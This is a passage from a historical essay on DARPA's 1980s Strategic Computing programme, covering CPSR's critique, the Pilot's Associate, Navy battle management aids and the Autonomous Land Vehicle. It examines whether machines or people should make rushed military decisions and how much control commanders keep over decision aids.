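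Millions of people know how to drive to a friend's house, but, as General Cushman had pointed out, nobody had fought the kind of war for which expert systems were supposed to give advice. Gary Chapman, a former Army Special Forces medic who became CPSR's executive director, warned in its newsletter against "automating our ignorance of how to cope with war" (quoted in the Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman Winner CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*).

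CPSR's argument was correct as a description of AI in 1985. CPSR wrote that current expert systems lacked the common sense "of even a small child", and DARPA had little evidence to the contrary. Strategic Computing's later failure to produce a general reasoning system also supports CPSR's view.

This is also the premise that has aged most. The premise was that common sense could enter a computer only after somebody had put it into words as rules. Today's language models pick up a great deal of it from enormous amounts of text and other data, so it no longer matters much that people can't list what they know. The comparison with a small child described the expert systems of 1985 and does not fit these models.

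The argument from missing knowledge is therefore much weaker now, but the argument from unforeseen events has weakened less, because a model that learned from examples can still make mistakes in a situation unlike any of them.

Suchman has continued to write about military AI. In *Algorithmic warfare and the reinvention of accuracy* (2020), she questioned whether automation makes armed forces better at identifying who is a legitimate target. That objection doesn't depend on how much everyday knowledge a machine has.

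### Would people do better?

Even if every step so far is right, the argument shows only that machines will make mistakes. People make mistakes too, and tired people with a few seconds to decide make many. To show that people should keep a decision, a critic has to compare their mistakes with those of machines.

Some invented numbers make the comparison clearer. Suppose officers who have to decide in a rush are wrong 20 per cent of the time. A machine is wrong in 5 per cent of the situations its designers foresaw and in 50 per cent of those they did not. If *u* is the share of situations that nobody foresaw, then

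machine's error rate = 5% × (1 − *u*) + 50% × *u*

When one situation in ten is unforeseen, the machine is wrong 9.5 per cent of the time and does much better than the officers. When half are unforeseen, it is wrong 27.5 per cent of the time and does worse than they do. Their error rates are equal when *u*, the share of unforeseen situations, is one third.

DARPA and its critics could both accept this formula but would disagree about the value of *u*, which the enemy partly controls in war.

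The radar in DARPA's story worked well until the enemy found a trick that the radar's designers had missed. After that, the enemy could create an unforeseen situation in every raid. An average error rate from peacetime tests would have been a poor guide to how the radar would perform against an enemy trying to defeat it.

The comparison also changes if the officers have time to make a few calls and think. Suppose they are then wrong only 2 per cent of the time. The machine cannot match that at any value of *u*, because it is wrong 5 per cent of the time even in the situations its designers foresaw. Giving the officers more time, through earlier warning or better protection for the forces they command, may therefore work better than buying a more capable machine.

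CPSR's own evidence fits this pattern. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman pointed to false alarms in the American missile warning system, which people with judgement and common sense had caught because there had so far been enough time. This is good evidence that people can catch false alarms when they have time to check, but much weaker evidence that they can do so when they have none.

CPSR did not claim otherwise. It wrote that DARPA was hoping for reliable decisions where there may be no way to achieve them, "with computers or with humans". This position is quite different from a simple preference for human control. If neither people nor machines can decide well in a given situation, the sensible response is to avoid that situation.

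A warning that every option is unreliable does not help the captain of a ship under missile attack, who has to choose one anyway. A government deciding what to build over the next ten years has more freedom. It can avoid forces whose safety depends on a decision that nobody can make well, or negotiate limits on the weapons that leave so little time to decide. The paper did not explore these possibilities, and ended by calling the arms race "a profoundly human political problem" that technology would not solve.

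They also gave no test for when a situation has become too fast for anyone, which makes the claim hard to apply outside the nuclear case. Air defence crews had been making decisions in minutes or less since the Second World War, often badly but sometimes well enough to save their ships.

### Technology as cause and cure

Finally, the critique argues that computers had helped make possible the faster weapons and better sensors that shortened the time for decisions, and that DARPA now wanted still better computers to cope with the shorter time. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought that earlier attempts to gain military superiority through new technology had left the country less secure.

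This is too strong as a general rule, because a technology can create a problem and still be the best available remedy. Aircraft made bombing possible, but aircraft with radar also helped defend against it. The argument works better for arms races, such as the contest to decide faster that AirLand Battle encouraged, which may leave both sides without the time they wanted.

Ron Newman put this objection more bluntly while the programme was still new, in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84* (Newman, 1984), a message sent from a Xerox address to an online AI discussion group. He reproduced a news report of Pentagon testimony about future "wars by computer" that the side with the better technology would win. Newman asked who the other side was supposed to be, since everyone knew Soviet computing was backward. He concluded that the United States was leading the way into another round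 of the arms race.

He had a point about computers, but much of the pressure on American forces came from elsewhere. The Soviet bombers and missiles that worried the Navy could arrive quickly and in large numbers without artificial intelligence, and they would still have existed if DARPA had cancelled its plan. American restraint might have slowed a future race in machine decision-making, but it would not have given a ship's crew any more time against the missiles already in service.

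Newman's other complaint was about research. Supporters of DARPA funding had often maintained that military and civilian computing had the same goals, but this programme was aimed specifically at "critical military applications". The group's moderator inserted a reply, arguing that earlier research on image understanding had also had military targets and had still been useful to civilian industry. The moderator was right on this narrow question, as the programme's later contribution to parallel computing showed. Neither he nor Newman settled the separate question of whether civilian benefits justify a military purpose.

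### The computer scientists' replies

Most computer scientists who commented on Strategic Computing cared more about whether the research made sense than about the nuclear danger. Mark Stefik's *Strategic computing at DARPA* (1985) gave the fullest assessment of this kind in *Communications of the ACM*, a few months after the CPSR article. Stefik, an AI researcher who also worked at PARC, found the plan ambitious and "basically sound", but he saw problems of definition and thought DARPA had perhaps scheduled too much.

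Stefik's verdict is surprisingly compatible with CPSR's. A reader could agree with him that DARPA was funding worthwhile research, and with Ornstein, Smith and Suchman that nobody should put the results in charge of a missile defence. The CPSR reviewers had said that the underlying technology was not their concern. The two reviews conflict only if the promise of the research depends on the military uses DARPA advertised.

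Stefik's reservation about the schedule, which Kahn had shared, proved justified. The description of the plan as "basically sound" has proved less accurate for the reasoning machines that gave the programme its name than for the computer hardware.

Peter Denning, a past president of the Association for Computing Machinery, defended the plan on more pragmatic grounds. Roland and Shiman quote him as explaining that DARPA wanted to rebuild the equipment and laboratories of academic computer science, and needed a programme that would "fly in the political real world". In his account, DARPA could sell the research by appealing to fear of foreign competition, and win over the Pentagon with visions of computer-based defences.

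If Denning was right, CPSR was attacking a sales pitch that many insiders did not take literally. This fits what is known of the plan's origins, since Kahn had wanted the research before anyone had settled on the applications. But it is an odd defence, because members of Congress and military officers had only the sales pitch to go on. CPSR had complained about this very problem, noting that researchers had promised automatic translation in the 1950s and that exaggeration was a regrettable habit in scientific proposals. It also noted that when a program failed to "understand" or "reason", its makers tended to change what the word meant. A policymaker who had not followed the change would go on believing the original claim.

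Denning's account comes from a chapter that Jon Jacky wrote for *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* (1987), which Chapman edited with David Bellin. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a later collection of his writings from the period, Jacky still calls the responses of the programme's advocates in the Defense Department "blustering" and accuses sympathetic computer scientists of "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections". Jacky is a partisan, so his summary deserves some caution. Stefik's review, at least, admitted faults in the plan.

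Jacky's more distinctive point was about researchers' relationship with their sponsor, DARPA. The agency had played a central part in launching American computer science, and for years it had funded general research without asking for many weapons. Jacky thought this formerly benevolent sponsor had become militant and politicised, which put researchers who relied on it in a difficult position. CPSR had raised a related concern about strict timetables and projects chosen to pull research towards military needs.

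Money certainly made the programme easier to accept. Roland and Shiman stress that DARPA offered new funds and left its existing computing budget intact, so no researcher had to lose a grant to pay for it. Commentators in the field doubted many of the claims but seemed to regard them as DARPA's problem. They worried more that the established laboratories would get most of the contracts. One participant at a 1985 conference said "We've got the money" and declared the programme already a success for that reason.

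Broad support among computer scientists is poor evidence for DARPA's claims about the battlefield, because few of them had examined those claims and fewer had any reason to challenge them. Those who took the money may still have been right about the research. Strategic Computing was only a small part of the Pentagon's work on AI, so winning the argument against it would have left most military AI unaffected.

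### DARPA's answer: machines that help people

DARPA replied that critics had misunderstood the role of the machines. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee that Newman reproduced, Robert Cooper described computers that would "aid humans in controlling the operation of complex military systems". Commanders would concentrate on the larger strategic questions while the computers dealt with the flood of information. Pentagon officials called men and computers "collaborators". Cooper also replied to the CPSR article in the March 1985 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, and the journal printed rejoinders from Ornstein and others that August.

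This answer has some merit, because the pilot's associate and the battle management system were decision aids. DARPA had promised "capable associates" that would add to a person's abilities, and it intended the pilot's associate to complement the pilot. The battle management system was supposed to suggest courses of action and explain the reasons for them, which would leave a commander free to refuse. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman described all three applications accurately, but then wrote as if DARPA's general aim were to replace people in critical decisions.

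The way CPSR quoted the plan made this easier. DARPA had written that leaders facing the unexpected would go on using computers for routine tasks but would "often" have to rely solely on their people. CPSR cut the mention of routine tasks and the word "often". It then joined the passage to DARPA's call for a new "quantum" level of capability, which in the original follows a discussion of crews in aircraft, tanks and ships who cannot absorb all their information. CPSR marked the cuts, and the extract still mentions machine "assistance", but it does not show that much of DARPA's case was about helping overloaded crews.

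But DARPA had also written about fully autonomous vehicles on attack missions, and about a missile defence that would leave people almost nothing to do. Cooper's assurances did not cover these. When senators asked him in 1984 about a president making a mistake, he suggested that technology might prevent it, which did nothing to reassure critics who feared exaggerated faith in computers. According to the historians Roland and Shiman, Cooper, who was DARPA's director, privately doubted that missile defence would work and was glad to hand much of the research to another agency. He was therefore closer to his critics on the application that worried CPSR most than either side's public statements suggested. Roland and Shiman also found that CPSR's opposition had raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon, where officers liked the idea of the war machines CPSR feared.

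A better argument for treating aids and automatic systems together, which CPSR did not make, is that a decision aid leaves the choice to a person only if that person can reject its advice. A staff officer with an hour can question a recommendation and look at the reports behind it, but a pilot with three seconds may have to accept it or do nothing. If the program's assessment is wrong, the pilot's formal right to refuse will not help much. The difference between an aid and an automatic system shrinks as the time for checking runs out, and DARPA was proposing aids because time was short.

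Gary Martins, a specialist in military AI whom Athanasiou quotes, warned in 1983 that commanders would not easily accept machines that seemed to threaten their autonomy, and that imposing such machines by order would be disastrous. He wanted designers to strengthen the position of the officers who would use them. Commanders' resistance might keep them from handing decisions over to a decision aid without noticing.

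Designers were already looking for ways to reduce users' reluctance to accept advice from computers. Doctors had been reluctant to use MYCIN, an expert system on infectious diseases, so its designers had it introduce information from its knowledge base with the words "you taught me". Athanasiou found the same phrase in a system for managing tank warfare in Europe. The phrase may have made officers more comfortable with the system's advice, but it didn't help them judge whether the advice was right.

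## Computer aids for pilots and commanders

The Pilot's Associate and the fleet battle management system were both decision aids, but a pilot had only seconds to check the advice, while a fleet staff often had hours. This difference only partly explains why the two projects had very different results.

### Five expert systems in a cockpit

DARPA wanted the Pilot's Associate to take over routine chores and watch for things a busy pilot might miss, such as the early signs of a malfunction. Each pilot would train his own copy, and the copies would automatically exchange some of what they learned. Experienced pilots would supply tactical advice that a novice could use on his first day of combat.

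Early studies divided the work among five expert systems. Two made assessments, two made plans and one communicated with the pilot (Banks and Lizza, *Pilot's Associate*, 1991). For the Air Force, Sheila Banks was the project's chief engineer and Carl Lizza was its manager.

If an enemy fires a missile at an aircraft with a stuck fuel valve, the situation assessor uses sensor data to identify what is approaching and from where. The system status monitor reports the valve and how much fuel the engines can still use. The tactics planner proposes a hard turn and flares, which burn hot enough to decoy a heat-seeking missile. The mission planner calculates whether the aircraft can still reach its target afterwards. The interface then selects what to display or say to the busy pilot.

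DARPA thought that just monitoring the aircraft's basic systems, such as power and hydraulics, could take several thousand rules. The computer would have to process them perhaps 100 times faster than existing technology allowed. The program also had to know about eight other subjects, including enemy aircraft, enemy defences, tactics and geography.

The associate would normally support the pilot, but DARPA also wanted it to start actions on its own "when prearranged". In DARPA's example, a pilot tells the computer beforehand how sensitive the controls should be if the wing is damaged, and the computer makes the change when that happens. This mild form of advance delegation is sensible because the pilot has chosen the setting himself, has no hand free to make the change, and will feel at once if it is wrong.

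Under the same provision, a pilot might also prearrange the release of flares whenever a missile warning sounds, which would waste some flares if the warning were false. He might even prearrange a shot at any aircraft that matches a certain description, and a mistake could kill a friendly crew. In its description of the associate, DARPA set no limit on what a pilot could prearrange.

John Retelle, who managed the Pilot's Associate at DARPA, and four co-authors came closest to stating a rule for keeping the pilot in charge. Their paper appeared in *Advanced Computer Aids in the Planning and Execution of Air Warfare*, from a 1986 conference held by AGARD, NATO's aerospace research group. They wrote that a pilot might have knowledge or priorities that the system lacked, and should therefore be able to redirect it, reject its solution or ask for another. They also wanted the system to explain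 its reasoning. They presented these as requirements for AI in combat aircraft generally, and left open whether such a system should only advise or sometimes take control.

This requirement amounts to human approval for ordinary advice. When an action is prearranged, such as releasing flares, the pilot has at most a veto, and only if he can use it before the flares leave the aircraft.

### Thirty minutes of flight in three hours

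DARPA and the Air Force chose two teams in February 1986. According to Roland and Shiman, Lockheed-Georgia received $13.2 million to lead a team of eight companies and universities, and McDonnell Aircraft received $8.8 million to lead a team of three companies. Lockheed worked on air-to-air combat and McDonnell on attacks against ground targets. Each firm paid half the cost of its work because it hoped the work would help it win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

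Lockheed gave its first major demonstration of the system in March 1988, in a simulated cockpit. The Good Science Project, a group that studies how science is funded, reports that the system found and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight.

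If the slowdown was uniform, advice that the pilot needed within two seconds would have taken 12 seconds, and the missile might have arrived by then. Closing the gap still looked feasible, because a sixfold increase in speed is only about two and a half doublings and much of the software was not yet running on the fastest machines available. The planners also expected better parallel computers by about 1990. For a second demonstration in November 1989, the developers rewrote programs in faster languages, moved some of them to faster machines and adapted the system to handle less perfect sensor data.

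*Pilot's Associate Demonstration One* (Pohlmann and Payne, 1988) describes four prototype expert systems that Boeing ran first on their own and then with a flight simulator. The paper focuses on a program that managed the information shown to the crew. This program drew on a situation assessor, a mission planner and a controller that connected the parts.

Lockheed also had difficulty joining the parts. Each expert system had its own objective, so the pilot sometimes got conflicting advice. One program might recommend slowing down to save fuel while another recommended speeding up for tactical reasons. Lockheed's solution was a "plan and goal graph", which linked the pilot's actions to possible plans, and those plans to his goals. If the pilot turned hard and released flares, the software could infer that he was trying to escape a missile and hold back advice about saving fuel.

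This was an engineering advance, but it made the advice depend on a guess about what the pilot intended. A hard turn may begin an escape or an attack. If the software guesses wrong, it may withhold advice the pilot needs, leaving him no chance to consider or reject it.

Speech recognition came closer to working at the necessary speed. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon University had a system that recognised 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Because of cockpit noise, the designers of the Pilot's Associate had to settle for a vocabulary of under 100 words, including about 50 commands. The Good Science Project gives "Fire!" as an example of a command. At 90 per cent accuracy, the computer gets one word in ten wrong. A pilot could tolerate that when asking for a map, but would want a separate confirmation before the computer released a weapon.

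By about 1991 it was clear that the Pilot's Associate would not go into service. The software still could not recognise certain enemy manoeuvres or predict the two aircraft's relative positions afterwards. Banks and Lizza wrote, in a passage quoted by the Good Science Project, that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". They mentioned reasoning under uncertainty, models of pilot behaviour, and ways to check that a knowledge-based system was correct, none of which faster chips would have provided.

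They argued that exposing such gaps was part of the programme's purpose, since DARPA had chosen the applications to advance research. This is a reasonable defence of the research spending, but the air force still did not have the help it wanted for its pilots. The project ended in 1992, but work on the idea continued. *User acceptance of an intelligent user interface* describes a helicopter version that the Army later paid for under a five-year, $80 million contract. *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009) proposed using the technology to help people who fly drones from thousands of miles away.

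### From a radar contact to an order

DARPA wanted one system for the fleet that would support an entire decision. Existing military computers could supply data and raise an alarm, but DARPA knew of none that directly helped a commander generate options, weigh uncertainty or balance conflicting goals.

If radar detected a group of aircraft 300 miles from a carrier, DARPA's system would first combine this report with intelligence, the weather and the positions of friendly forces into a single picture of the area. It would then list the enemy's possible aims, starting with the most likely, and explain the order. It would generate possible responses from past experience and the known capabilities of both sides. A very fast simulation, also built from rules, would project the outcome of each response. The system would then rank the outcomes and explain the ranking.

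The commander would then choose. The system would write the operation plan, send it to the units concerned and compare events with the simulation, so that the staff would know when to plan again.

Some invented scores show how much depends on the estimate of what the enemy intends. The system is comparing two responses, and each gets a score out of 100 for how well it would turn out:

| Response | If the aircraft are attacking | If they are scouting | Average with a 30% chance of attack | Average with a 60% chance of attack |
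|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send every available fighter | 90 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Send two fighters to identify them | 60 | 80 | 74 | 68 |

The system recommends sending two fighters if it puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, and all of them if it puts the chance at 60 per cent. The ranking of these two options switches at about 57 per cent. A commander who sees only the ranking will not know that a small change in one estimate would reverse it.

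That estimate was also the step AI was least ready for. Retelle and his co-authors used the Navy's E-2C, a radar and command aircraft that protects the fleet, as their example. Its operators received so much data that their displays were often cluttered and fragmented, which led to poor tactical decisions. The authors wanted a program that would predict what the enemy would do. But existing methods could interpret only a simple task with a clear goal, where time did not matter. An enemy pursues several uncertain goals at once, revises them often and acts under time pressure.

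DARPA's criteria for ranking the options included protecting friendly forces, damaging the enemy and the rules of engagement. A commander may accept less of one of the first two to get more of the other, but rules of engagement are orders. The system should therefore remove any response that breaks them, because otherwise a high enough score for damage could outweigh a prohibition. DARPA didn't explain whether the system would remove such responses or just rank them lower.

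The system was also supposed to change its own rules after each phase of an engagement, based on the results. Like quick changes to the radar's program, these changes would leave the commander relying on untested rules.

DARPA estimated that all this would take about 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions per second, plus another billion per second to understand ordinary English. The most powerful conventional computers of the time could execute 30 to 40 million per second, so the main task needed a machine roughly 250 to 330 times faster.

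### Fifteen hours to ninety minutes

The Navy work became two projects, one for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and one for the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson.

At Pearl Harbor, the developers set up a test room near the operations centre and fed it the same data as the headquarters. They kept it separate so that an error could not affect real ships. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. The Good Science Project attributes much of the project's success to this arrangement. The Navy could also judge the software fairly, since the staff could work on the same problem and compare answers.

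The first expert system arrived in June 1986. It monitored the readiness of the fleet's ships and helped the staff assign them to missions. If a destroyer broke down, officers needed to know which other ships were fit to replace it and what those ships would have to stop doing. By 1987 the Navy was using the system routinely, and Roland and Shiman report that it took 90 minutes to do work that usually took the staff 15 hours.

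This tenfold saving is the best evidence that any of DARPA's planned aids helped a commander, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in the 1983 plan. The program dealt mainly with the Navy's own ships, whose captains were not trying to deceive it. An answer that takes 90 minutes is also no use to a crew under missile attack, although it leaves the staff time to question the result. Four more expert systems were supposed to join this one. Work on the first of these began in August 1987, nearly a year late, and work on the other three did not start until 1988.

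The carrier's system had to deal with the battle itself. The Navy installed it on the Carl Vinson early in 1986, found it useful in exercises that May and took an improved version on a six-month tour of the western Pacific. Roland and Shiman judged that the system showed "real promise", but it could not operate in real time.

Secrecy was also a problem for its developers at Carnegie Mellon, because much of the knowledge the system needed was classified and the researchers neither had nor wanted security clearances. They built the software with invented data and gave a new version twice a year to a Navy laboratory, which added the real data. The laboratory removed everything classified before returning the software, so the researchers could not see the real data their program had used. The Navy partly made up for this by sending its own people to Pittsburgh for long stays.

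### The Army's three days and the Air Force's 12 hours

DARPA later added a project called AirLand Battle Management, named after the Army's doctrine. An Army corps, a formation of several divisions, took about three days to prepare a battle plan, and the project was supposed to cut this to two hours. The 97 per cent reduction that Roland and Shiman mention is therefore a goal DARPA set before anyone had built the system.

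The developers intended to build three linked expert systems to plan the movements of a corps, the movements of a division and the corps's artillery fire. The Army shared the cost from 1985 and set up groups at Fort Leavenworth, Fort Sill and elsewhere to collect rules from its own specialists. It tried out prototypes as soon as they were ready. Soldiers of the 9th Infantry Division gave enthusiastic reviews to one of these, an experimental program called ANALYST. The reviews suggest that the soldiers could use the program and liked it, but do not show that it helped them plan faster or better.

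The project also helped pay for TEMPLAR, an Air Force planning aid. Each day, air commanders issued an order that assigned every unit its targets, aircraft, weapons, refuelling and times. Peter Priest, an Air Force lieutenant, told the AGARD conference that preparing the order took more than 50 people about 12 hours, and that the intelligence they used might be 36 hours old. He predicted that TEMPLAR could make the work three to six times faster, with a quarter to a tenth of the people.

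Even if he was right, faster planning would have solved only part of the problem. If the intelligence is 36 hours old when a 12-hour planning session starts, it is 48 hours old when the order goes out. Cutting the session to two hours reduces this to 38 hours, about a fifth less. Tanks could have moved a long way in either case. To act on fresh information, the Air Force also had to collect and deliver it faster.

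TEMPLAR grew partly out of an earlier research program called KRS, which planned attacks on targets such as enemy airfields. KRS could plan a single mission in about a minute. Kevin Benner, one of the Air Force officers who presented it, estimated that people took two to five times as long, and sometimes longer. In one example, an attack closed an airbase that was due to launch four missions. KRS moved the missions to other bases within three minutes, keeping the same times over the target where possible.

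KRS stopped at the first complete plan that broke none of its constraints. Benner and his co-author, Michael Hilton, thought that nobody could define the best plan in general, because commanders' aims change. A commander may want to use as few aircraft as possible one day, and on another to destroy a target whatever the losses or to bring every crew home. The program did not account for the danger of friendly forces shooting down the aircraft or for the control of shared airspace. Planners would have had to remember that a plan could appear within a minute and count as valid without addressing either problem.

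### Choosing from the machine's list

The main objection to such aids is that a commander who picks from a machine's list in a few seconds may control very little. He can reject every option, but he cannot pick one that isn't listed, and he may not know the assumptions behind those he sees.

Robert Kruchten, an Air Force major, described a route-planning aid at the AGARD conference that found a path through dense air defences in less than half a minute. To save time, it assumed that a minute near the centre of a missile battery's range was about as dangerous as a minute at the edge. The route was also sensitive to any error in the batteries' positions. Kruchten acknowledged both limitations, but a pilot in a hurry would see only the route on the map, without them.

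*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning* tested different designs of a planning aid on 30 airline pilots and found that the design strongly influenced how they thought about the problem and how well they did. This is only indirect evidence about combat, because the pilots were planning airliner routes and were not under fire. Still, if the design of an aid can change how professionals think about a familiar task, giving a person the formal right to choose does not guarantee that they will choose independently of the aid.

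Smith, McCoy and colleagues discuss a possible remedy for programs that fail in unforeseen situations. Some researchers have proposed replacing automated systems with "cooperative" ones, in which a person and a computer solve a problem together.

With KRS, a planner could choose the target, aircraft and base himself, and the program would highlight any choices that conflicted, such as a base that had none of the aircraft he wanted. It could also fill in the rest of a partial plan without changing what he had already decided. Someone who starts with his own plan has already had to look at the situation, so he is better able to notice bad advice. But making a plan takes longer than picking from a list, and a pilot with a missile behind him does not have time to do it.

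The best reply to the objection is that a commander without the aid sees even less. Suppose 40 contacts appear on a commander's screen, four of them are hostile, and he has a minute to look. At five seconds each, he can examine 12. If he picks them at random, he will examine an average of 1.2 of the four hostile ones. An aid that has a 90 per cent chance of placing each hostile contact among the first 12 raises this average to 3.6, though he still has to decide in a hurry.

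I think this reply succeeds for sorting and ranking contacts, with one reservation.

The officer with the aid may assume that the contacts he has not looked at are harmless, while the unaided officer knows that there are 28 he has not checked. An enemy who learns how the aid ranks contacts will also try to make his bombers look unimportant.

The reply is weaker when the machine recommends what to do. An expert system can list the rules that led to its recommendation, but the list cannot include a consideration for which nobody wrote a rule. Commanders have always chosen from options prepared by staff officers, who also leave things out, but a commander can ask an officer what he rejected and why, and the officer may realise as he answers that he has overlooked something.

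Exercises could show how much control a commander really has. If an aid gives bad advice in ten of 100 cases and the commander overrules it only once, his review has caught at most one of the ten errors. The exercise should also count the times he overrules good advice, because people under pressure can misread correct information, as the crew of the Vincennes did in 1988.

### Data and judgement

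In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay (2023) offers an explanation of why some military aids work and others disappoint. He borrows from economists who divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Today's AI mostly automates prediction, which they define as filling in missing information. A program can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much you dislike getting wet and carrying one. As predictions become easier to make, good data and sound judgement become more valuable, and the organisation using the program has to supply both.

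Lindsay's argument about machine learning also fits the expert systems of the 1980s well. The Pacific Fleet received regular reports on its own ships, and its officers could tell the developers what information they needed about them. The Pilot's Associate, by contrast, had to interpret an opponent who was hiding his intentions. In the carrier example, the scores of 90 and 40 are judgements about how much it matters to lose surprise or leave part of the fleet uncovered. Somebody has to choose those scores, and officers and politicians may well disagree about them.

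He also thinks that the phrase "man in the loop" is misleading, because any military system contains many loops. One group maintains the data, another repairs the software, and others decide what the software should predict and who may see the results. At Carnegie Mellon, a rule about security clearances affected what the developers could learn from the system. The commander gives his approval after all this work and may know little about it.

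Lindsay's argument also casts doubt on the idea that faster battles require more intelligent machines. Machine learning works best when what it has learned about changes slowly, so if AI speeds up war, the technology may work less well. Lindsay therefore expects AI to be most useful to the military in logistics, administration and other work that resembles peacetime business.

He is probably too pessimistic about flying and fighting. He joked that war "at machine speed" was ten years away and always would be. *AI Agent Flies Fighter Jet Using On-Board Sensors* reports that an AI agent has since flown 27 intercepts against a live target in a modified fighter, using data from the aircraft's own sensor. This goes well beyond the Pilot's Associate, which was only supposed to help a pilot fly.

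In another series of tests, described by the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory (2024), a human "battle manager" in one jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled jets. Those jets then worked together to defeat two mock enemies with simulated weapons. The organisers had already decided which aircraft were hostile.

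## Robot vehicles and munitions that find their own targets

DARPA's third application, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, had no crew to advise. DARPA pictured a robot scout that could drive up to 50 km cross-country to a designated spot, pick out target objects with its sensors and report what it found. It would plan its route from digital maps, avoid obstacles the maps did not show, and use landmarks to work out its position. DARPA also listed "weapons delivery" among the missions such vehicles could support.

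### A scout at walking pace

The scout had to do all this at up to 60 km/h. DARPA estimated that its navigation program would need about 6,500 rules and would have to apply 7,000 a second. Existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, so the program had to run 70 to 140 times faster. DARPA estimated that vision would require 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what the most powerful conventional computers could manage, from machines no bigger than a small refrigerator.

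The plan's timetable was much less ambitious than this description. According to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a review by an American scientific advisory body, DARPA scheduled cross-country driving at 5 km/h for 1987 and only 10 km/h for 1989. Gage (1995), in *UGV History 101*, recorded what the vehicle achieved each year:

| Test | DARPA's target | What the vehicle did |
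|---|---|---|
| Road, 1985 | Up to 10 km/h | 3 km/h over 1 km of straight road |
| Road, 1986 | Up to 20 km/h | 10 km/h over 4.5 km with sharp curves |
| Road, 1987 | On the way to 80 km/h by 1990 | Average 14.5 km/h, maximum 21 km/h, over 4.5 km with obstacles |
| Cross-country, 1987 | Up to 5 km/h | Up to 3 km/h over 0.6 km |

(The Good Science Project gives 20 km/h for 1986, but Gage and the National Research Council both report half that.)

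In the first demonstration, the vehicle drove faster than its computers could process camera images. For about 15 per cent of the way, it followed a path the software had worked out from earlier images.

Off the road, the vehicle relied on a laser scanner that measured the distance to objects up to about 20 metres ahead. At 5 km/h the vehicle took 14 seconds to cover that distance. At 60 km/h it would have taken 1.2 seconds, and even a vehicle braking hard needs more than 20 metres to stop from that speed. DARPA's scout therefore needed sensors with a much longer range as well as faster expert systems.

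Cross-country trials continued for about a year. The vehicle reached 3.5 to 5 km/h over several kilometres and completed about three quarters of its runs. A person driving a pickup truck over the same course reached only 10 km/h. But the organisers had chosen routes free of obstacles under two or three feet high, which the scanner could not reliably detect. Ditches were also a major problem, and an enemy who knew this could have stopped the vehicle by digging one. The National Research Council warned that the trial speeds did not show how the vehicle would perform on unknown ground.

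### Why DARPA cancelled it

Vision researchers had thought the project was premature. Clinton Kelly, who managed DARPA's applications, asked some of them what milestones would be reasonable, found their answers too cautious and added about 20 per cent. The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised.

Martin Marietta, which built the vehicle, found that a shadow or a change in the light could make it behave differently from one day to the next. Its engineers also had to prepare for frequent public demonstrations. The Good Science Project describes obstacle-avoidance software that worked on the demonstration road but failed in a car park. When a DARPA panel reviewed the project after a demonstration in November 1987, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon called it "too much demo-driven". Robert Kahn had feared this when DARPA's director insisted on promising specific machines by set dates.

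DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, but few researchers wanted to use it, and it cost $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army, the intended customer, had no requirement for a robot combat vehicle. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which made it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the programme in April 1988.

Road driving improved quickly soon afterwards, through a method unrelated to expert systems. Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples. It learned to steer from examples of a person driving, so nobody had to write rules for what a road looks like. By 1991 it could steer at more than 80 km/h, a speed DARPA had originally aimed to reach by 1990.

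The scout also had to recognise what it found, and the programme had barely started work on that. According to the National Research Council, by the early 1990s nobody had worked on identifying even tree lines and other tactically important features. When the vehicle detected members of the test team in its path, it drove around them as it would around a rock. That is enough for a vehicle that only has to avoid people, but an armed one has to distinguish between kinds of people.

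### Armed robots on a cable

The Army's own armed robots were much simpler, and a soldier fired every shot. From 1982 the Army's Missile Command looked for ways to let a soldier fire an anti-tank missile without holding it on his shoulder. According to Gage, a prototype called the Robotic Ranger fired missiles by remote control in 1984, and the PROWLER robot fired missiles and machine guns in 1985. These tests led to the Teleoperated Mobile Anti-Armor Platform, or TMAP. Martin Marietta's version, described in *TMAP [Teleoperated Mobile Antiarmor Platform]* (1988), was a 750-pound vehicle that a soldier controlled through a 4 km fibre-optic cable. He steered it with a joystick while watching television pictures from its camera.

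Gage writes that in December 1987 Congress prohibited the Army from putting weapons on robots, and the Martin Marietta paper refers to "the weapons removed by Congress". The Army changed the mission to reconnaissance and kept the initials TMAP, which now stood for Teleoperated Mobile All-Purpose Platform. The Martin Marietta paper, however, gives the name as "Tactical Multipurpose Automated Platform".

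The extent of the ban is less clear. A remotely driven Marine Corps truck fired a heavy machine gun in demonstrations that began in May 1988, so the ban either covered only some projects or allowed tests. Although the Army's TMAPs had been disarmed, they still joined the truck in a live-fire exercise in September 1989, in which the vehicles pointed lasers at targets to guide Hellfire missiles and Copperhead artillery shells.

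Gage called the ban unfortunate but did not say why legislators imposed it. They may have worried about a runaway vehicle or a broken cable. If they wanted to keep people in charge of killing, they chose the wrong machine, because TMAP's operator could see the target and fired the weapon himself. The CAPTOR mine, already in service, chose its own targets, but it was not a robot in the sense Gage describes.

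The cable also weakened the argument that jamming made autonomy necessary, because radio jamming does not affect light in a glass fibre. The Marines' cable reached up to 30 km. Cables could snag or break and were no use for missiles flying deep into enemy territory, but they let a person keep control of a vehicle near the front line.

Congress later told the Pentagon to bring its scattered ground-robot projects under one office, which produced the *Unmanned Ground Vehicle Master Plan* (1991). According to the plan, remote control was already feasible, but "except for a few highly structured applications, autonomous operation is not". The software needed to match human abilities did not exist. Pentagon planners hoped to field highly autonomous ground vehicles by 2010.

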